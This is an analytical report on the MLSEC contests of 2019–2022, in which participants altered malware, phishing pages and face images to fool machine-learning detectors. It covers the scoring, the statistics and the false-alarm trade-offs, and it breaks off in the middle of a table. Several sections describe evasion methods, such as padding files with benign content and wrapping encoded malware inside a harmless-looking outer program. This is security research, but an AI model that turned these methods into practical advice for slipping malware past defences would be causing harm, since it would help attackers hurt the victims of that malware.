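# What the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) showed about deployed security systems

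## What the competition was and what it tested

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) was a public contest in which people altered malicious software so that machine-learning detectors would classify it as harmless. It ran every year from 2019 to 2022, and later editions also included phishing pages and pictures of faces. Security companies organised it and provided the prizes. The detectors came from the organisers or from contestants, and none was a complete security product. Applying the scores to the antivirus software on an office computer therefore requires knowing how those detectors worked and what the rules allowed.

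### How a static classifier judges a program

Antivirus software long relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malware. New malware that matches no signature goes undetected. Machine learning helps catch such malware. A model trained on large collections of harmless and malicious programs learns which properties tend to go with each, and can then classify a file that nobody has seen before. MLSEC's malware tracks tested static classifiers, which are models that classify a file from its contents without running it. The alternative, dynamic analysis, involves running the program and watching what it does.

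Windows programs use a format called Portable Executable. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes its parts in an account of the defence that won the 2020 contest. A header contains the machine type, the creation time and a table of the sections that follow. The sections hold the code, the data and the lists of functions that the program uses from Windows libraries. Extra bytes may follow the last section, and the program can often run without them.

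A classifier has to turn all this into numbers, called features. The EMBER classifier, a target in both 2019 and 2020, uses eight groups of them. Some are based on the file's structure, such as its header fields and borrowed functions. Others are based on the file as one long string of bytes, such as how often each byte value occurs or how much readable text there is. A series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, then combines the features into a score. The classifier was trained on a public dataset, also called EMBER, that covers about a million programs. Its makers could not legally release the programs, so they published the features instead. According to Elastic's *Introducing Ember*, the features for each file come with its hash (a fingerprint of the file), the month it first appeared, and a label.

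The score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a file that scores 0.51 is labeled malware and one that scores 0.49 is labeled harmless, although their scores are almost the same. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. A detection rate therefore means very little on its own, since a classifier that labeled every file malicious would have a perfect one. An attacker can evade detection by getting a file's score just under the threshold, without bringing it close to zero.

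### Why a program is harder to alter than an image

Most academic work on fooling machine learning had used images. A researcher shifts some pixels slightly, and the model mistakes a bus for an ostrich, while a person still sees a bus. Endgame, the first sponsor, announced the contest in a blog post, *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, which points out that images and programs are both sequences of numbers, but changing one byte of a program may corrupt the file format or destroy what the program does. The byte may belong to an instruction or to the address of one.

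The goal also differs, because an altered program has to behave like the original, whereas an altered image has to look like it. Ceschin and Botacin, two contestants from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, complain in their slides *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) that many published methods produce malware that no longer works. Quiring and colleagues also point out that the attacker edits a file but the model scores only its features, and the two do not correspond one to one. An attacker may know which feature values would lower the score without knowing which bytes to change, or whether any working program has those values.

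The constraint is looser than it sounds, because a program file contains areas that the classifier reads but the running program never uses. Quiring and colleagues call this mismatch the semantic gap. Content placed in these areas changes the classifier's features without changing the program's behaviour.

Endgame also conceded that the exercise was somewhat artificial. Real attackers more often change their source code, or the way they compile it, than edit a finished program. MLSEC's contestants received finished programs that other people had written, so in this respect they had fewer options than malware writers do.

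### 2019: three open models

Hyrum Anderson worked at Endgame, a company that sold protection software for individual computers, and had already attacked malware classifiers. *Bot Vs Bot* (Anderson, 2017) presented a software agent that learned by trial and error which harmless-looking changes got a malicious file past a model. In late October 2018, he proposed a contest to Zoltan Balazs, who had just given a talk at a conference on antivirus testing. Balazs was chief technology officer of MRG Effitas, a firm that tests security products. According to his account in MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, Anderson's team would supply the models, Balazs would build the website, and the two men would look for malware samples together. VMRay contributed the sandbox, the isolated machine on which the organisers ran altered files to see whether they still worked.

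They opened the contest in August 2019 at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, under the name Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition. In the joint press release (Endgame, 2019), Anderson said he hoped to attract researchers who knew how to fool image recognition, and that competitors could "highlight weaknesses or oversights" in current anti-malware products. Endgame had its own anti-malware product, a static machine-learning engine, and argued that public testing improved security more than secrecy did.

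Contestants received fifty working malicious Windows programs. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, counted 21 malware families among them, including password stealers, banking trojans and programs that give an attacker remote control of a computer. Clark (2019), in *Characterizing attacks on AI systems*, quotes the organisers' rule that a modified sample earned one point for each model it bypassed, provided it still worked. There were three models, so the maximum score was 150 points. No file could exceed 5 MB. The winner received an expensive graphics card, on condition of publishing the method.

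The attack was white-box, meaning that contestants had the source code and the parameters of all three models and could study them at home for as long as they liked. The models were:

- MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. It turns each byte into eight numbers and passes 128 filters over the file in blocks of 500 bytes.
- Non-negative MalConv, which has the same structure but no negative weights. It can add up evidence of malice and cannot set evidence of harmlessness against it.
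- The EMBER classifier, built with a software library called LightGBM, which works from the features described above.

Endgame warned in its announcement that none of the three models was "production-worthy". They were "naked" models, with no allow-list of programs known to be safe and no block-list of programs known to be malicious, and their training data was comparatively small. The organisers had also adjusted the thresholds until every model detected every contest sample. At these thresholds, the EMBER model raised fewer than 5 false alarms per 1,000 harmless files, while the two neural networks classified more than half of all harmless files as malicious.

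Not every item on that list made the attackers' job easier. The low thresholds made the two networks harder to evade than they would have been at settings a customer could tolerate, because an attacker had to push a file's score further down. The false alarms show how badly the networks separated malicious files from benign ones. The missing block-list probably made little difference, at least if such a list works by hash, because any change to a file gives it a new hash. The larger difference between these models and a product is everything that surrounds a classifier on a customer's machine. Endgame itself advised layering defences, so that a file that got past one would still face the next.

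The sandbox made the scores meaningful, because a file that evades every model but crashes when run is not a threat. When run, each altered program had to leave the same traces as its original, such as the files it created and the servers it contacted, which security analysts call indicators of compromise. For about three weeks in 2019, however, the platform rejected some valid samples and accepted some invalid ones, and Ceschin and colleagues saw the organisers reset the scoreboard many times. Balazs and Anderson checked the winning entry themselves before confirming it.

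### 2020 and 2021: contestants build the defences

By the second edition, both founders had changed jobs. Anderson was at Microsoft, which became the sponsor, and Balazs was at CUJO AI, which supplies security software to internet providers and became the host. VMRay and MRG Effitas stayed on as partners. The organisers replaced "Static" with "Security" in the name and split the contest into two halves. Contestants submitted their own detectors in the first half and attacked those detectors in the second.

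A defence could use any training data and any method, but Quiring and colleagues report three limits. It could flag at most 1% of harmless files as malicious, had to detect at least 90% of malware, and had to answer within five seconds. The organisers tested the first two on a holdout set, a collection of files that the contestants never saw. These conditions fixed the worst fault of the 2019 competition, because a model that flagged half of all harmless files could no longer enter. They were still fairly lenient. On a computer with 10,000 harmless program files, a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms, and a detector that only just met the second condition would miss one in ten malicious programs even before attackers modified them. Quiring and colleagues left dynamic analysis out of their defence because of the time limit.

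Attackers could no longer inspect the models. Microsoft (2020) described the new format as a black-box threat model with "hard-label" answers, meaning that each query returned only a verdict of malicious or harmless. Without a score, an attacker cannot tell whether a change has brought the file closer to the threshold. Contestants still had fifty samples and earned one point per model evaded, but the file size limit fell to 2 MB to reduce the load on the servers. Ties went to the contestant who had sent fewer queries. The rule matters for realism because many nearly identical files might alert a defender, and the organisers noticed that people became much more cautious about submitting.

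Only two defences qualified in 2020, so the organisers added an EMBER model as a third target. The contest was only partly black-box. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) explains that everyone had access to the EMBER model and that only the other two were secret. One of those two came from Ceschin and Botacin, who also entered as attackers and so knew two of their three targets well. The rules allowed contestants to enter as both defenders and attackers, and CUJO AI recommended doing so in future contests. According to the same account, Balazs chose samples that all three models detected and that left consistent traces in the sandbox. Every evasion therefore began with a file that the model had detected, which is the right design for measuring the effect of an alteration, but the fifty files are not a fair sample of malware in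 general.

The sandbox check failed again when Balazs introduced a larger fault while fixing a small one. For the last five days of the contest, the platform approved every file, including files that crashed. The organisers had already decided that Ryan Reeves had won the attack half when they found the error. He lost first place when they corrected the scoreboard.

In 2021 NVIDIA joined the sponsors and registrations doubled to more than 120. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), six defences passed the false-positive test, which raised the highest possible malware score to 300. The organisers also banned a technique that Ceschin and Botacin had used successfully in earlier years, in which the altered file writes a hidden copy of the original malware to disk and starts it from there.

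The competition added a second track the same year, on phishing, the use of fake web pages to trick people out of passwords and other private data. Kaspersky's *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* explains that contestants altered ten pages to fool seven models, and earned a point whenever a model's score for a page fell below 0.1. In this track, contestants did see the scores. The altered page had to look exactly like the original on screen, which the organisers checked by comparing screenshots. The organisers chose phishing to attract people with no experience of malware, because a web page is much easier to edit without breaking it than a program is. In CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners* (2021), Balazs said that the company had built the phishing model only for the contest and had kept it "easy enough to be beginner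 friendly". A high score against such a model is therefore weak evidence about the phishing filters that companies use.

### 2022: phishing and faces

The fourth edition had no malware track for attackers or defenders. Anderson had moved again, to Robust Intelligence, which tests machine-learning systems. He and Balazs ran the contest with Eugene Neelou of Adversa AI, which specialises in attacks on AI.

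The phishing track grew harder. The previous year's contestants had disguised the text of their pages and had the browser restore it on loading, so CUJO AI trained some of the new models on the page as the browser assembles it (CUJO AI, *MLSEC 2022*, 2022). The track now had eight models and ten pages. *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024) gives the maximum score as 80 points, with the same cut-off of 0.1 and the same requirement that the page look unchanged.

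For the face-recognition track, Adversa AI supplied pictures of ten celebrities. Contestants had to alter each picture so that the model identified it as each of the other nine people, which made 90 images. The platform measured how confidently the model misidentified each altered picture and how closely the picture resembled the original. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) had stated that only faces that looked identical to the originals would earn points, but resemblance ultimately did not count towards the score. Contestants could disfigure a picture without losing points, so the track had no equivalent of the sandbox check that made the malware scores meaningful. The organisers also removed all query limits, and the face-recognition service received 891,640 queries.

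CUJO AI told contestants that the malware tracks "might come back in the future". No later edition appears to have followed.

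## How often the contest models were evaded

Contestants evaded every model in every malware contest. In 2019 and 2020, at least one contestant got all fifty samples past all the models, and in 2021 the best attacker achieved 196 of 300 possible evasions. Yet the published evasion rates for individual defences range from less than 0.2% to 94%. Much of that spread arises because the rates use different denominators, and some of the rest comes from how much the attackers already knew about each model.

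| Contest | Models | Best score | Next best | Winner's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 2019 | 3 | 150 of 150 | 150 | none needed (open models) |
| Malware, 2020 | 3 | 150 of 150 | 47 | 741 |
| Malware, 2021 | 6 | 196 of 300 | 167 | 600 |
| Phishing, 2021 | 7 | 70 of 70 | 70 | 320 |

### The scores

About 70 people registered in 2019, and MRG Effitas reports that 11 of them evaded at least one model. William Fleshman reached the maximum of 150 points on 28 August, and a second contestant did so a few hours later. Perfect scores are not very surprising, since the 2019 models were open and weak. CUJO AI (2020) quoted Anderson as saying that "dozens of other researchers" had achieved high scores. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 11, which is more exact and came from Balazs, who ran the scoring platform.

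The 2020 contest hid two of its three models, and far fewer people did well. CUJO AI counted about 60 registrations and five people who evaded at least one model. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning team's attack, which scored 150 points with 741 queries. The next three teams scored 47, 44 and 1. A contestant could have scored 47 points, less than one per sample, by evading only the open EMBER model.

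Nobody had a perfect malware score in 2021. Ceschin and Botacin won again, with 196 points and 600 queries. The runner-up had 167 points and 3,004 queries, and the third-place contestant had 114 points and 55,701 queries. According to CUJO AI, the top contestants got between 25 and 32 of the fifty samples past all six models. The best score fell from 100% in 2020 to 65% in 2021. Some of that fall may reflect progress by the defenders, but the organisers had also doubled the number of models and banned the technique that won in 2020.

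The phishing track of 2021 was easier. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) reports that nine contestants took part and four scored the maximum of 70 points. Kaspersky's team won because it used the fewest queries, 320. Sending all ten pages to all seven models once took 70 queries, and CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 to solve the track, even with some inside knowledge. The seven models were versions of a single one. Each version limited the values of more features than the one before, to keep contestants from fooling it with extreme values. Kaspersky noticed that the last three versions often gave the same score. A disguise that beat the hardest version was therefore likely to beat the others, and 70 points represent far fewer than 70 separate successes. For 2022, CUJO AI named the winners of the phishing and face-recognition tracks without giving their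 scores.

### How contestants beat PEberus

PEberus, which Quiring and colleagues built at the Technical University of Braunschweig, held up best of the defences in 2020. It combined three kinds of protection. Several different classifiers judged each file, since a change that fooled one might not fool the rest. Other checks looked for suspicious content in parts of the file that the running program never uses, where contestants in 2019 had put harmless-looking material. PEberus also kept a record of earlier queries, which can expose an attacker who sends successive variants of the same file.

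The winning team began with the method that had worked in 2019, adding text from harmless programs and random bytes to the malware. Ceschin and colleagues report that 36 of the altered files evaded EMBER and eight evaded needforspeed, the team's own defence. None evaded PEberus.

The team then stopped editing the malware and placed it inside a new program that would release it when run. EMBER classified all fifty of these files as harmless. To fool needforspeed, the team made the outer program resemble a harmless one that comes with Windows. By this point 21 files had also got past PEberus. The outer programs were almost identical, so the team guessed that PEberus was recognising pieces of the malware inside the other 29. The team encoded the hidden malware to leave no recognisable pieces, and all fifty files got through.

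PEberus's layers had different weaknesses, but all of them examined the same visible bytes, and none could read the encoded part. The checks for unused areas also failed, because the outer program used the hidden content. A defence could in principle extract and decode the content before classifying it. SECRET (2020), the blog of the research group to which Ceschin and Botacin belonged, says that the contest's five-second limit left too little time for this. Products have time limits too, but they may have another chance to detect the malware when the program starts and the malware appears in its original form. After the 2021 ban on writing the original malware to disk, Ceschin and Botacin switched to a version that unpacked it in memory, which the rules allowed.

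The 2020 evasion rates were 23% for PEberus, 58% for needforspeed and 94% for EMBER. These rates are not a reliable ranking of robustness, because the attackers did not know the three models equally well. EMBER was open to everyone, needforspeed only to the winning team that had built it, and PEberus to no attacker outside Braunschweig. The evasion rate was higher for models that more attackers could inspect. The 2019 method never evaded PEberus, which suggests that its design also mattered, but the scores do not show how much of the remaining difference came from secrecy.

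### Expert changes and optimised attacks

Much of the research on evasion uses optimisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly finds and makes the small changes that lower a model's score most. Kaspersky's malware team tried this in 2021. It trained its own neural network on the EMBER data, assuming the defenders would too, and calculated how a file's features should change for that network to classify it as harmless. It then built files with those features. In the team's own tests, the files evaded both the network and models of completely different design. In the contest, five of the six models still detected them, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change to a file could evade it.

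Kaspersky suggested that the contest models might not have used the features the team had changed, or might have neutralised the changes first. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the organisers had suggested that defenders cut off the last sections of a file before classifying it, and the team had put some of its additions there.

The team then fell back on its knowledge of Windows programs to work out which features probably mattered most to the models and which of those it could alter without breaking the file. It made the malware resemble a harmless system program. The modified files scored about 180 points before the sandbox check, enough for second place, but many of them then failed the check. The team finished sixth, which corresponds to 86 points in Ceschin and Botacin's published table. Kaspersky partly blamed faults in the contest's testing system, which had forced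 the team to test files on its own, slightly different machines.

Kaspersky concluded that simple, hand-designed changes won, and Ceschin and colleagues had said much the same a year earlier. But the contest favoured such changes because it gave verdicts without scores and broke ties by query count, both of which put algorithmic attacks at a disadvantage. Kaspersky had optimised its attack against a substitute model, and the attack failed to transfer to other models.

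Optimisation did not always do badly either. *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* (Mosquera, 2021) reports that Alejandro Mosquera, the 2021 runner-up, combined automated searches with manual changes and led for most of the contest. The scores therefore support only the claim that knowing the file format helped more than knowing the latest algorithm against unfamiliar models that return only verdicts. This is still a problem for defenders, because malware writers already know the file format.

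### Why 23% and 0.2% are not comparable

PEberus had an evasion rate of 23% in 2020. A year later, CUJO AI announced that attackers had evaded the top models less than 0.2% of the time. The two figures are percentages of different things, so they don't show that defences became a hundred times better in a year.

Quiring and colleagues calculated the 2020 rate as a share of the validated evasive files, meaning altered files that still worked and had evaded at least one of the models. SECRET gives the counts as 65 evasions for PEberus, 165 for needforspeed and 270 for EMBER. Only a total of 286 files fits all three percentages. That total excludes files that all three models detected, so the 23% is the share of already successful files that evaded PEberus.

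The 2021 figure is a share of "almost 90,000" submissions, including first attempts, repeated uploads and files that evaded no model. Ceschin and Botacin list query counts for ten contestants that add up to 86,860, which is presumably the same total. Their own defence was the best, allowing 162 evasions (0.19%). Mosquera's was second, with 193 (0.22%), so only the winner was below 0.2%. The weakest of the six defences allowed 1,840.

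The total also seems to count each file several times, once for each model. CUJO AI described the winners' 600 queries as "600 queries over 6 models" and put their efficiency at one query for every two evasions. The winners achieved 196 evasions, so that ratio is correct only if they sent 100 files to six models each, which gives about two evasions per file. With 600 separate files, it would be about one evasion for every three files. CUJO AI explicitly counted once per model in the phishing track, where it said that ten pages sent to seven models used 70 calls. The four query counts that Ceschin and colleagues give for 2020 also fit this method, since all are divisible by three, the number of models that year.

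If every file in 2021 counted as six queries, each model received about 14,500 files, and the best defence missed 1.1% of them. These figures are approximate. Seven of the ten query counts are not divisible by six, so either contestants must sometimes have sent a file to only some of the models, or some requests must have failed.

The same arithmetic works for 2020, when the models checked files 5,654 times in all, according to CUJO AI.

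| Measure | PEberus, 2020 | Best defence, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasions | 65 | 162 |
| Share of all queries | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| Approximate share of files seen | 3.4% | 1.1% |

On a like-for-like basis, the hundredfold gain shrinks to about threefold, and even that may not be real. The contestant with 55,701 queries made 64% of the 2021 total. Without that contestant's files, each model received about 5,200. If none of the 162 evasions came from that contestant, the best defence missed 3.1% of everybody else's files, which is nearly three times its overall 2021 rate and almost the 2020 rate. The real figure is likely to be lower, since the contestant scored 114 points and so probably produced some of the evasions.

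Other habits also inflated the denominator. Mosquera had no sandbox of his own, so he used many queries just to upload files to the organisers' sandbox. Sending the same bad file again raises the query count but does not make the defence stronger.

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one version that works, and the failures matter only if somebody notices them. The most informative figure from 2021 for judging the threat from such an attacker is the 25 to 32 samples out of fifty that top contestants got past all six defences. In their 2020 attack, Ceschin and colleagues averaged fewer than five queries per sample, if one file sent to three models counts as one query. They suggested that so few attempts might not trigger an alarm on a company's network. Their count leaves out a good deal of preparation, since they tested files in their own sandbox before submitting them and had copies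 of the 2019 models to practise on. An attacker without these resources would probably need more attempts.

### Fifty files and a handful of attackers

Each malware contest used only fifty samples, so its results may not support firm conclusions. If an attacker got nine of the fifty past a defence, the evasion rate would be 18%. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 10% to 31% if the samples were independent random draws from all malware. It would be hard to distinguish this defence from a rival that missed six or thirteen files.

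The objection is much weaker for the perfect scores. When all fifty files evade detection, the same calculation puts the lower end of the interval at 93%, and a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion. Fifty files are enough to show that an attack works, but too few to rank defences that perform similarly.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. The 2020 samples came from 30 malware families, but two families supplied more of them than any other, and the winning team treated all fifty in much the same way. CUJO AI's designers expected this problem when they planned the phishing track, because they thought a given trick would probably beat a model with every page or with none. To the extent that this holds for malware, fifty files inside the same kind of outer program are closer to one trial than to fifty, and the true uncertainty is much larger than the formula gives.

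One team scored 150 in 2020, which means it got fifty files past PEberus. PEberus was evaded 65 times in total, so all the other contestants together contributed at most fifteen evasions. The 23% figure therefore largely measures one team's success with one technique. PEberus would have looked nearly unbeatable if that team had not entered, and it might have looked much worse if two more teams of the same ability had taken part. The small number of successful contestants does not show that the models were hard to evade, because many people who register for a contest may never make a serious attempt.

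SECRET's results with needforspeed show how much evasion rates depend on the attackers. Before the 2020 contest, the group tested the model on 594 altered files from 2019, all of which had evaded that year's models. It detected 88.91% of them. In the contest, 58% of the validated evasive files got past it. The two percentages have different denominators, but they show that a defence that copes with last year's evasion methods may do badly against people who can adapt to it. SECRET doubted that the defenders' ranking was representative, because it depended on the attackers' abilities.

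Some of those attackers had also built the models. The team that built needforspeed evaded it with all fifty samples, which made up at least 50 of the 165 evasions recorded against it. In 2021 the two best attackers had also built the two best defences, and CUJO AI said that knowing their own models gave them "a slight edge". The advantage can only have been partial, because Ceschin and Botacin had built just one of the six models and made 196 evasions, at least 146 of them against other people's models.

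The scoring faults affected totals in the middle of the table more than those at the top. Fleshman's entry had passed the organisers' own check. The Paraná team uploaded its final files on 6 September 2020, about a week before the platform began to approve every file, so that fault cannot explain its perfect score. In Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, the 2020 runner-up reports that the scoreboard showed him with 84 points when the contest ended. After the organisers corrected the results, he had 47 points and had moved up from third place to second.

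## What the defences cost in false alarms

The contest scores are based only on results for malicious files. A defence that labelled every file malicious would have allowed no evasions, and it would have won if there had been no separate test on harmless files. Lowering the threshold makes any detector harder to evade but causes more false alarms, so an evasion rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

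### Why a product cannot call everything malicious

Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on most computers, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and only just meets the contest's conditions, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 malicious files and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. If a lower threshold increases the detection rate to 99% and the false positive rate to 5%, the detector catches nine more malicious files but raises 3,996 more false alarms. People who check alarms like these soon start ignoring them.

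According to Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, antivirus products are designed around minimising false positives because they were first sold to home users, who would abandon a product that kept interrupting them. Companies also run their models on hundreds of millions of machines, where a change of 0.1% can produce an overwhelming number of false positives, according to Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*. If 100 million machines each scanned one new harmless program, wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would produce 100,000 false alarms.

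Holt and Raff note that investigators who already believe a computer is infected may prefer false alarms to missed malware. An oversensitive model could be useful to them, but it would be unsuitable as antivirus software on an office computer.

### Clean Windows files in 2019

To measure the false alarms caused by the organisers' low thresholds, Ceschin and colleagues ran the models on the 448 programs and 2,422 libraries (files of code that programs share) in a fresh Windows installation. They also ran the models on about 150 uncompressed malicious files from a public repository. The table gives the share of each group that the models flagged as malicious.

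| Model | Windows programs | Windows libraries | Repository malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 71.21% | 56.40% | 65.35% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 87.72% | 80.55% | 54.77% |
| EMBER (LightGBM) | 0% | 0% | 67.23% |

Both neural networks flagged a larger share of the clean Windows programs than of the malware, so at these thresholds an alarm from either network was no evidence that a program was malicious. Attackers who evaded these networks were therefore evading detectors that no customer would have kept running.

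EMBER did far better, raising no false alarms on the 2,870 clean files, but those files all came with Windows, so the result doesn't show how EMBER handles other harmless software. Ceschin and colleagues also compressed harmless programs with a popular tool that many malware writers use, and EMBER always flagged the compressed versions. A company that distributes its own software compressed this way would get many false alarms from EMBER.

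### Training on evasive malware

An obvious response to evasion is to train the model on evasive files. Ceschin and colleagues tried this in 2020 with needforspeed. The original version was trained on 1.6 million labelled EMBER samples, and a second version was also trained on the 594 altered files from the 2019 contest. The team tested both versions on its new evasive samples and on clean Windows programs. The added training cut the share of evasive samples missed from 100% to 0%, but raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 78.54%.

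These two results probably come from the same change. The team had made its evasive files resemble a harmless program that comes with Windows, so a model that starts classifying such programs as malicious will also catch the imitations. Even a model that flagged 78.54% of all files at random would have caught about 39 of the fifty. Ceschin and colleagues concluded that their evasive files were very difficult to tell apart from harmless ones, even for an updated model.

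*kipple* (Applebaum, 2021) describes a similar problem in the defence that finished third in 2021. One of its three models was trained on malware hidden inside harmless programs, and it flagged every clean file in Applebaum's own collection. The training malware had been hidden inside those same clean files, so the model had learned to recognise them. Applebaum raised that model's threshold to 0.85 and added a fixed list of known clean files, which prevents false alarms only for the files on it.

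The 2020 experiment shows that retraining can ruin a detector, but with one model and one set of clean files, it can't show how often this happens or how bad it usually is. The clean files came from Windows, and the false positive rate could have been much lower on software from other publishers. In 2019 the same team had filled its altered files with material from Windows system files, so the retrained model may have learned to flag Windows material in particular. The team also reported only one pair of error rates for each version. A higher threshold might have removed many of the false alarms and kept some of the new detections.

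### The 1% test and ordinary programs

The organisers' 1% limit on false positives, which they checked on a hidden test set, restrained the defenders. PEberus combined several components and flagged a file as malicious if any one of them did, so their false alarms added up. Ten components that each flagged a different 0.1% of harmless files would together have reached the limit. Quiring and colleagues kept only signatures that matched no harmless program in their collection.

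Quiring and colleagues also decided against a stronger version of their record of earlier queries. It would have stored every file, including those judged harmless, and flagged a series of similar files as an attack. They feared that the organisers would submit the same harmless files more than once and disqualify the defence for flagging them. A product would face much the same problem, because successive versions of a legitimate program are often nearly identical.

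But a defence could pass the test and still be unusable. In 2021 Kaspersky's team submitted ordinary programs such as Notepad, Paint, 7-Zip and PuTTY to the six accepted defences, along with many Windows system files. The winning defence flagged most of the clean files, and other defences flagged some too. Kaspersky published no counts, so we can't calculate a false positive rate. Ceschin and Botacin, who built the winning defence, ran into the same problem when they attacked their own model. They wanted to imitate a harmless program that imported many functions from Windows libraries, but couldn't find one that the model classified as harmless.

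Kaspersky blamed the hidden test set, which it thought was too unrepresentative to measure the models' quality. It also suspected that the contestants and the organisers had both used EMBER. If so, a model could have passed by fitting that dataset closely, without learning what harmless software looks like in general. The overlap is plausible, but Kaspersky inferred it without access to the hidden files.

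The way the winners, Ceschin and Botacin, tuned their model may have contributed to its false alarms. According to their slides, an early version detected 27.48% of the evasive files from previous contests and raised no false alarms on clean Windows programs. They then compared different training data and thresholds, again using Windows programs as the clean files. These tests could not reveal false alarms on software from companies other than Microsoft. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because Kaspersky's clean files included Windows programs.

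Researchers have also made this mistake outside the contest. Holt and Raff, whose group later developed MalConv, recall that users in a first field trial complained that the system labelled everything as malware. All of the group's harmless training files had come from a clean Windows installation, so the model had learned to look for Microsoft's copyright notice as a sign that a file was harmless. This worked well in the laboratory but failed on other developers' software.

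Kaspersky proposed adding more clean files to the hidden test set. That would help only if the files came from many publishers and preferably were newer than the public training data. More files from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate for that source.

### Two opposite biases

A static classifier tuned for everyday use could be easier to evade than the contest models were, because a model that flags most ordinary programs is difficult to fool by imitating one. The winning 2021 defence allowed only 162 evasions, but it would probably have allowed more if its threshold had been set to keep false alarms at a level customers could tolerate. False alarms may therefore also explain part of the drop in the best attack score between 2020 and 2021.

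The lack of other product layers biases the results in the opposite direction. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a three-layer detector based on what is publicly known about commercial ones. The first layer compares a file with lists of known malicious patterns and known clean programs. The second is a static classifier that uses EMBER's features, and the third classifies the program by its behaviour in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer.

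In most versions of this system, the static classifier has two thresholds. The system accepts files that score below the lower one, blocks files that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the third layer, which takes several seconds instead of a fraction of one. An intermediate score therefore delays a file but need not cause an alarm. MLSEC's defenders had no such middle option, because the contest required a final verdict within five seconds. A company with a layered product can use a stricter static classifier than a contestant could, provided that the later analysis clears most of the harmless files.

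Extra layers do not always improve security. Ponte and colleagues explain that testing a component alone can underestimate the security of the whole system, because earlier layers may weaken an alteration before it reaches that component. Such a test can also overestimate the system's security, because attackers can concentrate on the files that get past every layer. In the system built by Ponte and colleagues, a file that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the third layer. They found that this filtering saved computing time but gave attackers more opportunity to evade detection.

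Measures that reduce false alarms can also help attackers evade detection. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, cite Cylance, a commercial product whose makers had exempted certain families of programs, including an online game, to reduce false positives. Other researchers used that exemption to evade the product. Song and colleagues hypothesize that commercial products rely on simple features partly because these classify files quickly with few false alarms.

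The two biases in the scores don't cancel out, because oversensitivity affects conclusions about static classifiers, while the missing layers affect conclusions about complete products. The contest didn't measure the size of either bias.

### Whether the trade-off has eased

Newer research reports a much smaller increase in false alarms than the 2020 retraining experiment did. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) trained several models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless files. The harmless files came from Windows and online software repositories. Each defence could also learn from 1,033 evasive examples. The researchers then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had detected, and counted a file as resistant if every attack failed.

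They measured ordinary detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one. The table shows some results for models based on decision trees.

| Model | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER features, no special defence | 97.5% | 75% |
| EMBER features, trained on evasive examples | 97.6% | about 95% |
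| Only features that the example attacks never lowered | 93.8% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features, score can only rise as they increase | 76.2% | 100% |

Training on evasive files did not lower AUC, but making a model completely resistant reduced performance. The model in the last row is monotonic: an increase in any feature can never lower the malware score, so an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless content. Quiring and colleagues had included a monotonic model in PEberus as an additional defence, while accepting that such models generally detect less malware.

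The more varied clean files may explain part of the difference from 2020. The attacks were also easier to prepare for. Gimenez and colleagues describe a single software package for their attacks, so the defences had probably trained on the same kinds of alteration they later faced. Each attack had one minute per file, whereas MLSEC's best attackers had weeks and invented new methods when one failed.

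AUC is also a poor guide to false alarms. It averages performance over all possible thresholds, but a product normally has to work at one that gives very few false positives. A model could score 1% of harmless files above every malicious file and still have an AUC of 99%. At any threshold that kept its false positive rate below 1%, it would detect no malware. Training on evasive files could therefore have changed the false positive rate at the threshold a product uses, even if the AUC stayed the same.

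A fairer comparison gives every model the same false positive rate. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) does this by adjusting each model's threshold on harmless files, then attacks only the malware that all the models detect. This makes the sample somewhat unrepresentative, because it leaves out malware that any of the models misses. In 2020, MLSEC also used malware that all three models initially detected, a set of fifty files, but it set only an upper limit on false positives. One defence could therefore be far more sensitive than another and look more robust for that reason alone.

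The trade-off between protection and false alarms seems to have eased against automated attacks of a known kind. Gimenez and colleagues' results don't show how large the trade-off would be for the same protection at a false positive rate of 0.1% against human attackers who can change their methods.

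## What tests on real products add, and how the contest is cited

Researchers have tried similar alterations on commercial security software. Two groups scanned files from the 2020 contest with VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with many antivirus engines. Others attacked installed antivirus products and the malware filter in Gmail. The commercial engines were harder to evade than the contest models, but none detected every altered file.

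### The 2020 files on VirusTotal

Zoltan Balazs, the contest's co-founder, scanned the first ten of the fifty samples in four versions. CUJO AI reports the average share of engines that flagged each version as malicious.

| Version of the ten files | Average detection |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 79% |
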